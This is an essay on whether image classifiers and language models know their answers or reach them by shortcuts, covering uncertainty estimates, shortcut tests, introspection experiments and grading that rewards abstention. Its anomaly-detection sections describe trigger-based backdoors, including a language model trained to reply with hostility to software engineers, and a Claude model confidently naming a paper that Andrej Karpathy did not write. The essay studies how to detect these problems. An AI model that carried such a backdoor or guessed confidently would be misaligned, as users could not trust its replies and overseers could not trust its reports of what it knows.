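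But Smith's success is a coincidence that is very unlikely to happen twice, while the framing gives the right answer for 98 patients in 100. Vandenburgh uses the stopped clock to point out another difference. Reading a clock is a good method that fails in this case because of bad luck in the surroundings, whereas a shortcut is a flaw in the method itself.

The Blue Bus case is a closer parallel. A bus causes a crash, and the only evidence of who owned it is that the Blue Bus company operates 80% of the city's buses. Blaming that company would be right four times in five. Yet it seems wrong to say anyone knows a Blue Bus was responsible, or to make the company pay on this evidence alone. The figure would be 80% whichever company's bus had caused the crash, just as C's framing would be the same if C were healthy.

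Everything a classifier learns is statistical, including the link between clouded lung tissue and disease, so relying on statistical evidence is not the problem in C's case. The answer for A is better than the answer for C because the disease causes the clouding, so A's scan would probably have looked different if A had been healthy.

In the third case, which comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, someone drives through an area full of barn façades that look exactly like barns. The driver happens to look at one of the few real barns and believes it is a barn. This belief rests on good eyesight and a real barn, but it could easily have been false. Many philosophers deny that the driver knows it is a barn, though others disagree.

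The barn case fits patient A better than patient C. Vandenburgh imagines a classifier that recognises Covid correctly but mistakes SARS for it. Where SARS is rare, this error hardly matters. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even the correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because a patient diagnosed with Covid could easily have had SARS instead. A's answer could therefore stop being knowledge if enough other patients had SARS, even with the same network and the same scan.

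### Which situations count as similar

The safety condition depends on what counts as a similar situation, and the distance between images is a poor guide to that. If a patient stands a few centimetres further to the left, almost every pixel can change even though the situation is nearly the same. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the distance between the copy and the original is zero, but the two situations have little in common. Vandenburgh uses examples like these to argue that engineers can't determine safety from their usual distance measures alone. Virani and colleagues had the same difficulty with their search for neighbours.

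For the SARS case, Vandenburgh suggests counting a possibility as nearby if it is probable enough given the classifier's output. This doesn't separate patients A and C, because 2% of the 500 earlier patients with scans like A's were healthy, and the figure for C is the same. If the threshold is 1%, both answers are unsafe, and if it is 5%, both are safe.

To separate them, we have to ask what caused the answer. If this patient had been healthy and everything else had stayed the same, would the classifier still have output "diseased"? It would for C, but probably not for A. Philosophers call an answer sensitive if it would have changed in such a case, and they usually distinguish sensitivity from safety. Vandenburgh comes close to this condition when discussing shortcuts. If a classifier has correctly identified a gull in front of water, the test is to put a warbler in front of the same water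 and see whether the answer is still "gull".

The condition applies to the final answer, so a network may use an irrelevant feature along the way and still pass. Vandenburgh gives an example with two inputs, x and y, which can each be 0 or 1. The program has to report x. It computes

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0. When x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3, depending on y. The irrelevant input y changes z, and a tool that looks for influential features would rightly list it, but it never changes the answer. Similarly, if the framing raised C's score from 0.95 to 0.98 and the threshold was 0.8, the diagnosis would not depend on the framing.

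### The reliabilist reply

A reliabilist can accept that nobody knows C's diagnosis on the basis of the score, and still ask why a hospital should care. On this view, strange features matter only if they make the classifier less accurate in use. Grote and colleagues describe a version called computational reliabilism, which tries to justify trust through formal tests, trials under varied conditions, a record of successful use and expert judgement, without examining the classifier's inner workings. Medicine offers some support, since doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism is unclear if trials show that they work. If the ward never changed its framing or its mix of patients, the classifier would continue to be right 98 times in 100.

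A hospital deciding whether to use a classifier needs to know how it will perform in future, and past accuracy is a poor guide to its performance after a change of framing. Knowing which features the network responds to helps predict which changes will make it less accurate.

High average accuracy can also hide a failure when conditions stay the same. Suppose 1,000 patients have scans with C's framing, and 980 of them have the disease. A network that looks only at the framing classifies them all as diseased, so it is 98% accurate but wrong about all 20 healthy patients. The reliabilist can reply that the hospital should measure accuracy separately for healthy patients from that ward. This is a good reply, but it means checking what the classifier does when the framing is present and the disease is absent, which is what Vandenburgh wanted. The remaining difference is practical, since the hospital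 has to wait for enough healthy patients with confirmed diagnoses, whereas an engineer can reframe an existing scan immediately.

The weaker part of Vandenburgh's argument is the claim that we should act without further inquiry only on what we know. Insurers set premiums using figures like the Blue Bus company's 80%, and doctors often start antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive. If a treatment is cheap and harmless, a probability of 0.98 may justify it even if that probability comes from the framing, provided the framing still predicts the disease as well as it used to and the doctor has some reason to believe that it does.

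### Why disagreement does not reveal patient C

Suppose the framing and the lung tissue always indicate the same diagnosis in the training scans. One network uses only the lung tissue and another uses only the framing, and each gives the correct label a score of 0.98 on every scan. As with the two candidate networks in the section on Bayesian learning, more data of the same kind would not favor either one, so a Bayesian learner that started with even odds would keep them.

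Even this learner would have zero epistemic uncertainty about C. C's scan has both the framing and the diseased tissue, so both networks give it 0.98. The networks reach that score for different reasons, but measures of uncertainty compare only the scores.

A real ensemble may not contain both hypotheses. Suppose that half of the training scans have C's framing, and that 98% of those patients are diseased, compared with 2% of the others. A network that predicts 0.5 for every patient has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69, while one that has learned only the framing has a loss of 0.10. If the framing is easier to learn than the patterns in the lung, the network will probably learn it first, leaving little loss to drive it to learn the lung patterns. A large network can reduce the remaining loss by memorising the exceptions. Because this applies to every member of the ensemble, they may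 all learn the same shortcut, which is another error that the spread of their predictions doesn't measure.

The best defence of uncertainty estimates is that doubt should appear when it is needed. Suppose a healthy patient arrives from C's ward. The network that uses the lungs gives a score of 0.02 for "diseased", and the one that uses the framing gives 0.98. The average is 0.50 and the epistemic part of the uncertainty is 0.86 bits, so a learner that has kept both hypotheses refers the patient to the doctor. Once the healthy diagnosis is confirmed, the odds shift to 49 to 1 in favour of the lungs. The defender can add that C's own diagnosis was correct, so the lack of doubt about it harmed nobody.

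This works only if the learner has both hypotheses. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) tested ensembles of three networks on handwritten digits whose colour gave away the label. When half of the training images were coloured, the networks were 95% accurate. When all of them were coloured, the networks relied heavily on colour and accuracy fell to 41%. Yet their epistemic uncertainty was still high, so ordinary ensembles do sometimes disagree about a shortcut. However, the reported estimates cover only the least confident fifth of predictions, so they don't show how often the networks confidently agreed on a wrong answer.

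### Training networks to differ

Engineers can also train two networks together on the labelled scans and add a penalty when they give the same answers on a separate set of unlabelled scans. Suppose this set contains 1,000 scans from other wards, and the framing and the lungs point to different diagnoses in 200 of them. Two networks that both use the framing agree on all 1,000. If one of them uses the lungs instead, they agree on only 800, so the penalty is smaller. Both pairs fit the labelled scans equally well, so training favours the pair with the smaller penalty. A doctor can then diagnose a few of the 200 disputed scans to show which network to keep.

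But the penalty rewards any difference, medically relevant or not. Suppose the brightness of the bottom corner also matched the diagnosis in every labelled scan. If a network that uses the corner disagrees with the framing network on 500 unlabelled scans, training will select it over the one that uses the lungs. The engineers would then have two networks that rely on shortcuts, and neither would be a useful classifier. Adding more networks makes it more likely that one will use the right feature, but doesn't guarantee it.

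The unlabelled scans must also include some where the framing and the lungs point to different answers. If the two always agree there too, a network that uses the lungs makes the same predictions as one that uses the framing, so the penalty can only push the networks towards some other feature or towards mistakes.

### Testing for shortcuts

A direct way to test whether C would still have been called diseased if healthy is to change the suspect feature and leave the rest of the image alone. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping the side markers between a Covid-positive and a Covid-negative X-ray. In their published outputs, the network's probability of Covid for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive image it fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so at a threshold of 0.8 the diagnosis would have stayed the same.

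Editing an image may itself affect the network's score, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a control. No random swap lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score as much. The researchers also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the upper corners, where they tended to be in positive images. The predicted probability rose from about 0.001% to 0.8%, a large increase in the odds but not enough to change the diagnosis.

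A swap can test only a feature that somebody already suspects. To find features to test, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the side markers, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or arrows that doctors had drawn on the images.

They also trained a pair of image-generating networks to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but also added or removed side markers and altered the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class. This shows that the generated changes included most of the features the classifiers used, but not how much each one contributed.

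Testing a classifier on images from another source can reveal a shortcut even if nobody suspects a particular feature, and it showed that the Covid networks relied on shortcuts. A classifier can still pass such a test if the same shortcut works in both sources. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative cases in a similar way in both Covid collections, so part of the AUROC of 0.76 at the new hospitals may also have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues therefore conclude that signs of Covid accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

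Researchers can also test the data before training a model. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as a link in the data between the label and an irrelevant feature. The link becomes a shortcut only if a model bases its decisions on it. Some spurious correlations come from the world, as when waterbirds appear in front of water, and others come from the way people collected the data.

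*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for shortcut correlations by checking whether detectors for particular features, such as sharpness or contrast, can tell the positive from the negative images in a collection. They could in COVIDx, a widely available set of Covid X-rays assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A collection that passes has been checked only for the features that have detectors. More data does not reliably fix the problem, as *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out, and the problem is not limited to Covid or to one type of network.

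### Detecting an unusual mechanism

All these tests examine a classifier or a dataset in advance. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on keeping advanced AI under human control, proposed checking each output as it appears. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the hypothetical example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The cameras may show the diamond because it is still there, or because a thief has tampered with them. The model correctly predicts the same picture in both cases.

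The proposal is to collect cases in which the diamond really stayed in the vault and explain, in terms of the model's internal computation, why it predicts a diamond in those cases. For a new prediction, one then checks whether the same explanation applies. If it doesn't, the prediction is a mechanistic anomaly, even if the input looks ordinary.

Researchers often test the idea on backdoors, because they know which outputs have an abnormal cause. An attacker trains a network to behave normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as a small checkerboard pattern, which makes the network give the attacker's chosen answer. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) detect such cases in four steps.

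1. They collect a small set of trusted inputs that the network is known to process normally.
2. They make many small random changes to the network's weights.
3. After each change, they record the loss on every trusted input and on the new input. Since the new input has no label, they use the network's original answer in its place.
4. They check whether the losses rise and fall together. A low correlation with the trusted inputs counts as an anomaly.

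If a network recognises aeroplanes by their wings, damaging its wing detector raises the loss on all ordinary aeroplanes. The damage does not change the loss on an image that the network calls an aeroplane because of a checkerboard pattern.

Keenan and colleagues rated methods on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 means the attack stops working without reducing accuracy. Across seven attacks and four image collections, their method averaged 0.93 and the next best 0.83 when the attacker had altered 5% of the training images. When the attacker had altered 0.1%, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers also used the threshold that gave the best rating in each test, which a hospital could not do because it would have to choose a threshold in advance.

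The results for language models were stronger. One model gave hostile replies whenever a user's biography implied they were a software engineer. The new method detected these replies with an AUROC of 0.98, while the best method based on the network's internal activity reached 0.76. The evidence beyond backdoors is still preliminary.

### Right answers from a faulty rule

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, studied a case closer to patient C's. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained one kind of name, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another, such as Bob. They then trained anomaly detectors on the models' normal processing, using easy questions with Alice-like names, and tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like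 cases among hard questions with new names.

A faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and Johnston and colleagues report those cases separately. A standard detector, which measures how far the model's internal activity is from its usual pattern, had an average AUROC of 0.83 on these cases for Mistral and 0.75 for Llama. It did slightly worse when the faulty rule gave a wrong answer. The detector can therefore sometimes identify a bad reason behind a correct answer, which none of the uncertainty measures could do.

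The results varied a lot between tasks. On arithmetic, the best detectors were almost perfect for both models. On city populations, the best AUROC was 0.99 for Mistral but 0.58 for Llama, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule. On sentiment, the best detector for Llama reached 0.74. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that the methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

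An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could also do well by reacting to the name and ignoring how the model had reached its answer. When the test used sixteen names of each kind, detection got worse or stayed the same on every task but one.

Patient C raises a further difficulty because the framing was part of the network's normal mechanism from the start. If the trusted scans come from the same wards as the training data, the network uses the framing on many of them too, so C's scan will correlate well with those. Keenan and colleagues say their method needs examples with trusted mechanisms as well as trusted outputs. To assemble such a set, the clinic would already need to know which scans the network judges by the lungs.

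The theory behind their method doesn't cover C either. It relies on the fact that a hidden backdoor must not disturb the network's normal answers. The backdoor therefore tends to depend on combinations of weights that hardly affect those answers. A shortcut that helps with thousands of ordinary scans need not be confined to such combinations, but a rare, genuine form of the disease might involve an unusual mechanism and set off a false alarm.

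*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of ARC's researchers, says that the group has mostly set the idea aside for now, and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. ARC is working on the earlier step of explaining why networks perform well at all. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director argues that anyone who understood why a model's predictions are good on the training data could predict when they would get worse under new conditions. For the clinic, that would mean learning about the framing before the ward changed it. The director puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

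### Whether the classifier needs access to its grounds

The classifier outputs only a score, and an engineer or a detector looks for the grounds of that score. Internalists about justification would say that something is missing, because a believer should be able to tell what a belief rests on. Externalists would say that the right connection to the facts is enough. People recognise a friend's face without being able to list the features they used, and it would be odd to deny that they know who it is. By that standard, the network's answer for patient A can be as good as knowledge even though the network has no record of what the answer was based on.

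Vandenburgh asks whether a classifier's users can know that its outputs are correct, which makes the question about the doctor rather than the network. The doctor sees 0.98 for both A and C, and can treat them differently only if somebody has found out what the scores depend on. Adding an output that names the grounds, such as "lung tissue", would not solve this, because the network would also have to learn that output from data and could get it right by a shortcut.

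Access to the reason for an answer does matter when circumstances change. Suppose the ward starts framing its scans differently. A radiologist who remembered judging C by the framing could reconsider that diagnosis and every other one made the same way. The network stores no link between its answers and the framing, so it can't identify which answers to reconsider, and it will keep scoring scans as before until somebody retrains it.

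## Whether language models can tell what they know from what they guess

An image classifier outputs only scores, but people can ask a language model how sure it is of an answer and what the answer is based on, and get a fluent reply. The same network produces both the answer and the reply, but the reply does not necessarily depend on whatever produced the answer.

### From images to text

A language model is also a classifier. Its input is text, and its classes are the tokens (words or parts of words) that could come next. The network computes a logit for each of many thousands of tokens, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In the first and longest stage of training, the label is the token that came next in a text somebody wrote. Later stages reward answers that people or automatic graders prefer.

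A token's probability is therefore a probability about text, and it can differ from the probability that a claim is true for two reasons. The first is that the same claim can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model continues "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" at 0.70 and with "a" at 0.12. The "a" can begin "a city on the Spree called Berlin", which makes the same claim, so the remaining 0.30 doesn't mean the model is 30% unsure of the capital. Finding the probability it gives the claim would require adding up the probabilities of every way of saying it.

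The other reason is that people write false things. If 70% of the texts about knuckle-cracking say that it causes arthritis, a perfectly calibrated model of those texts gives that claim a probability of 0.70, whatever doctors have found. Multiple-choice questions solve the first problem, since each option can have a single letter, but they don't solve this one.

### Five definitions of knowledge

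Researchers have often said that a language model knows a fact if it fills in a blank correctly, even though the same model might put "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is" and "Hamburg" after a longer sentence with the same correct answer. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a language model.

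| Definition | What the model needs | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | The claim is true. The model is confident of it and of everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it. | Ask about the claim and a large sample of its consequences. |
| Justified true belief | The claim is true, the model is confident of it, and there is a justification. | Find a training text that states the claim, or check the reasoning that leads to it. |
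| Knowledge as a basic notion | The claim is in the model's store of knowledge. | Find such a store, which nobody has done. |
| Intellectual virtue | The claim is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth. | Show that the model distinguishes reliable sources from unreliable ones and relies on the reliable ones. |
| Predictive accuracy | The claim and its relevant consequences are probably true and believed. | Ask about the consequences that matter for the task. |

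Fierro and colleagues credit the second definition to the philosopher Robert Nozick. He is better known for replacing justification with the sensitivity condition, which the previous section describes. That condition is not among the five definitions.

Fierro and colleagues tried some of the tests on a small model, Llama 3 8B, with the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that they are, and that they have hair or fur. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which implies that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the first definition. When asked to explain step by step, it listed the features of mammals and matched them to the platypus correctly, so the researchers count the belief as justified. The model also passes the last definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right for nearly all mammals.

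The first definition seems too strict. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, and a zoologist might say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning they typically don't. The second test is too easy to pass if the model writes the explanation after answering. A correct explanation shows that somebody could justify the claim, but the model may have reached its answer in some other way. The virtue definition comes closest to excluding such cases because it doesn't count success by luck, but it is also the hardest to test.

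This definition was the most popular in a survey by Fierro and colleagues of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 62% agreed with it, as did 57% of the computer scientists. The two groups differed more on whether the language models of 2024 knew anything. Of the philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of the computer scientists said yes and 31% said no.

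### Training models to predict their own accuracy

None of the five definitions requires the model to tell its knowledge from its guesses. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested whether ten small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) could learn to do this. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without first writing out any reasoning. The science and arithmetic questions came in four-option and ten-option versions, making five datasets in total.

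1. The researchers gave the model a question and recorded the probability it gave to the correct option. They call this the model's accuracy on that question.
2. They added a small set of trainable weights to a copy of the model, along with a probe that turns the copy's final internal activity into a number between 0 and 1.
3. They trained these additions so that the number, computed before any answer, came as close as possible to the recorded accuracy.
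4. They tested the result on categories of question that they had left out of the training, such as philosophy or ophthalmology.

The training left the copy unable to answer questions, so it served as a separate predictor for the original model. Before training, the researchers asked the models to state their expected accuracy in words, and the answers had almost no correlation (0.04) with the true accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it had risen for every model and dataset. Some of the gain may come from reading the prediction from a probe instead of asking for it in words.

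Yax and colleagues then looked at what the predictors had learned. They compared the trained confidence with accuracy and also with consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours one option over the others:

consistency = 1 − entropy of the option probabilities / log(number of options)

Consistency is 0 if all options are equally probable and 1 if a single option has all the probability. It does not depend on which option is correct.

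On the medical questions, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The predictor had learned to estimate how consistently the model gave the same answer. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The other models mostly followed the same pattern. On the science and medical questions, the correlation with consistency was higher by 0.12 on average, and on arithmetic the correlation with accuracy was higher by 0.27.

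Yax and colleagues propose distance from the predictor's training questions as the explanation. Their arithmetic test consisted of easy multiplications, and the training set had included easy additions and medium multiplications. Philosophy is much further from the other science topics. Two other results support this explanation. Predictors trained on arithmetic went back to tracking consistency when tested on science or medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from its 100 nearest training questions, the closer confidence was to consistency rather than accuracy, with a moderate correlation of 0.49. However, the clearest case of confidence tracking accuracy comes from a single subject, arithmetic, where wrong answers may be unusually easy to predict from the type of sum.

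Consistency tracking appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects, while accuracy tracking appeared later and was limited to questions similar to the training questions. When the researchers attached the probe to the middle of the network instead of the end, consistency tracking remained but accuracy tracking largely disappeared.

Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, because the predictor uses the model's own internal state. They compare accuracy tracking to what an outside observer could learn from watching the model answer similar questions. For example, a teacher can tell from marking a pupil's homework that the pupil gets long division wrong, without access to the pupil's mind.

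### Why a consistent error looks like knowledge

Consider three questions with four options each. The first probability in each row belongs to the correct option.

| Case | Option probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, firmly held | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| No idea | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, firmly held | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

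A predictor that uses only consistency can identify the second case, but it must give the first and third the same confidence. Suppose a model puts 0.97 on one option in each of 100 questions, and 85 of those options are correct. The average accuracy is then 0.83. If the predictor can't tell the 85 from the other 15, its squared error is lowest when it outputs 0.83 for all 100. That estimate is good for the group as a whole but far too high for the 15. The 1,000 patients who all scored 0.98 posed the same problem.

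This also explains why Qwen3.5-9B's confidence never fell below 25% on the four-option medical questions, although its accuracy was close to zero on many of them. If the predictor measures how consistently the model answers, its output should be lowest on questions where the model spreads its probability evenly across the options, and accuracy on those questions is 25%.

Language models learn from texts that contain mistakes, so they can learn a common falsehood as firmly as a fact. Asking the model the same question again would not expose the error, because it would give the same answer. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model. Their arithmetic predictors did detect firm errors, but they had used an answer key, which is information from outside the model, to learn where the original model went wrong on similar sums.

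Suppose the clinic replaces its image classifier with a language model that reads a written description of each scan and gives "diseased" the same probabilities as before. The consistency is 0.86 for patients A, B and C, and 0.03 for D. If the clinic then trains a confidence predictor on its confirmed cases, the predictor can learn how often the model is right about descriptions like A's. But B's description resembles none of those cases, so the predictor would have to rely on consistency and would give B high confidence too. This would mislead a doctor in the kind of case where it matters whether the model is guessing.

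People may not do much better. In a 2021 experiment cited by Yax and colleagues, Caziot and Mamassian found that people's confidence in what they see follows the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy.

### Familiar names

Some models contain an internal signal for whether a subject is familiar. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced what determined whether its model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered questions about people. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something people can name. One group of features, active by default, led the model to reply that it couldn't answer. When a question mentioned a well-known person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features became active and suppressed this refusal. When the question used an invented name, Michael Batkin, the "known entity"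 features stayed inactive and the model declined to answer.

The researchers then activated the "known" features while the model processed the question about Batkin, and the model answered that he played chess. So the features helped cause the decision to answer.

The mechanism can also fail without any interference. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact, the known-entity features may still suppress the refusal, so the model guesses. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write.

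Like the search for neighbours in the training data, this signal can flag an unfamiliar case such as patient B. But recognising the subject of a question is different from having evidence for the answer, and a model can recognise a person from a thousand texts that never mention where they went to school. Humans make a similar mistake. As Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, psychologists have found that people's sense of whether they remember something can come from familiarity.

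### Reports of injected thoughts

The known-entity features affect whether the model answers, but the model may not be able to report on them. When a model writes "I'm fairly sure, because I remember reading it", it may simply be writing what people write in such situations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test for this, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced in late 2025. The experimenter changes the model's internal state in a known way and checks whether the model's report matches the change.

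To inject a thought, the experimenter finds the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as "bread", and adds it to the model's activity while the model reads a prompt. In the prompt, the experimenter tells the model that a researcher may or may not have injected a thought and asks whether it notices one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of the injections and almost never reported one that had not happened. Lindsey concludes that current models have some functional awareness of their internal states, but calls this ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

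Singh and colleagues set two conditions for a stronger claim. The first is privileged access, meaning the report must depend on internal states in a way nobody could work out from the input alone. The second is that the model must represent its own states as states, not merely be affected by them. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever total activity exceeds a threshold. The rule could detect injections reliably, but few people would say it introspects.

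Another kind of experiment failed the first condition. Researchers had sorted sentences into two groups by a model's internal activity, shown the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. The models did better than chance, but this need not have come from access to their own activity. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input words alone, before the model had processed them in context, and it did as well as the models or better. When they based the groups on an arbitrary direction in the model's activity, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy dropped almost to the level of always choosing the larger group.

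Injected thoughts meet the first condition by design, since the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues therefore asked whether the models were detecting injections or just anything unusual. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the model's activity alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

With two possible replies, "injection" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B repeated Lindsey's result. They detected a fair share of injections and raised few false alarms on normal trials, but they also reported injections on gaslight trials. "Injection" may have been the less wrong of the two replies there, since something had clearly been done to steer the model. Singh and colleagues then offered a third reply for manipulation through the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen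 mostly chose "nothing". Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original test doesn't show that the models can introspect, not that they are unable to.

Other experiments disagree about whether models can identify an injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), argue that models detect that something is wrong but can't identify the concept. Kulveit, in *Latent Introspection* (2026), reports some ability to identify it. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied any injection in its replies, although its internal activity contained clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI might work, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. With nine possible concepts, the model's answers carried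 1.05 bits of information about which one had been injected, compared with 3.17 bits for perfect identification if all nine were equally common. So, at least in this model, the answers reflected more than a general sense that something was wrong.

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of these experiments in December and repeated them on many models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other explanations can account for much of what looks like introspection. He thinks these explanations generally undermine the case for introspection, though not conclusively. Outsiders can't run such tests on the most capable models because they can't access the models' internal activity, so he thinks the companies now have to show that their models are different.

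Even a clear success in these experiments would leave open whether a model can tell what it knows from what it guesses. A model that could name every injected concept might still be unable to say whether its answer about patient C came from the framing or the lung tissue. To do that, it would need access to the causes of its answers, but the experiments test whether it notices an injected concept.

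Models also seem to lack the knowledge of themselves that an outside observer would have. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports quick experiments in which leading models could not tell which version they were and judged their own abilities badly. Anthropic's strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, gave about the same estimate of its general capability as the much smaller Haiku 5.5. Both had the chance to learn from many hard tasks in training, but apparently kept no usable record of how well they had done. Models barely changed their estimates when Variengien let them test themselves with code and web access.

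### Grading that rewards abstention

Even if a model can detect when it is likely to be wrong, it needs an incentive to say so. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing each answer correctly, guessing on 100 questions earns about 10 points and abstaining earns none. Developers who select models for high scores will therefore select ones that guess.

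Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3 and abstaining earns 0. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only if p is above 0.75. At 0.80, answering earns 0.2 points on average, and at 0.70 it loses 0.2. The person who guesses on 100 questions with a 10% chance of being right now scores about −260 points. More generally, a penalty of k makes answering worthwhile when p is above k / (1 + k), so a penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50% and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. This is equivalent to Chow's rule for abstention. A wrong answer scores 4 points less than a right one and abstaining scores 1 point less, so c is 1/4 and the threshold is 1 − c.

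The rule rewards a model that can tell which of its answers are likely to be right. Suppose a model would be right 95% of the time on 50 questions and 35% of the time on another 50. If it can't tell the two groups apart, it has a 65% chance of being right on any given question, so it should abstain on all 100 and score zero. If it can, it should answer only the first 50, which would score about 40 points.

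But the rule gives the same reward for any signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, whether it is a confirmed source, a familiar name or the style of the question. The model assigns a probability of 0.98 to its answers for patients A, B and C, so it answers for each of them, with an expected score of 0.92 points. If B's true probability is only 0.50, the true expected score is −1, but the model has no way to detect this. Like every loss on single answers, the penalty rewards accurate probabilities, not having good grounds or reporting how little evidence there is.

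### How often current models abstain

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers in its AA-Omniscience benchmark, so the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question gets 0. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions, which covers 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than correct ones.

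Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference is the share of questions it answers wrongly, about 12%. It declines or only partly answers another 9% or so, and about 87% of its full answers are right.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right. The figures above imply a rate of about 57% for Fable 5.2, so when it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (at its medium setting) and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which is too small to know very much, has the third lowest, at 8%.

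A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't require much knowledge. A model that got 20% of the questions right, 4% wrong and declined the rest would have a rate of 5% and a net score of only 16. A high rate doesn't prove poor self-assessment either. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, so a model that estimated its chances perfectly would still give some wrong answers. Measuring how well a model tells its knowledge from its guesses would require its probability of being right on each question, as estimated by the model, as well as the totals.

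### "I know" and "I believe"

Some researchers have instead tested whether language models understand the words "know" and "believe". In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) built a test called KaBLE from 500 true sentences on subjects such as history, law and medicine, and 500 false versions of them, each with a detail changed. They put every sentence into 13 kinds of question and gave the resulting 13,000 questions to fifteen models.

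One kind of question is "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is always yes, even if p is false, because the speaker has just stated the belief. The models answered correctly 92.1% of the time when p was true but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. When the user said they believed that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis and asked whether they believed it, GPT-4o replied that it could not determine this. When the question attributed the false belief to James or Mary instead of the user, accuracy was 80.7%.

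Suzgun and colleagues also found that the models did not reliably apply the rule that only truths can be known. The rule matters most in nested cases. For example, if James knows that Mary knows something, then Mary does know it, and it is true.

These results concern models from 2024 and earlier, and findings of this kind become outdated quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known experiments on newer models and found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% were much weaker.

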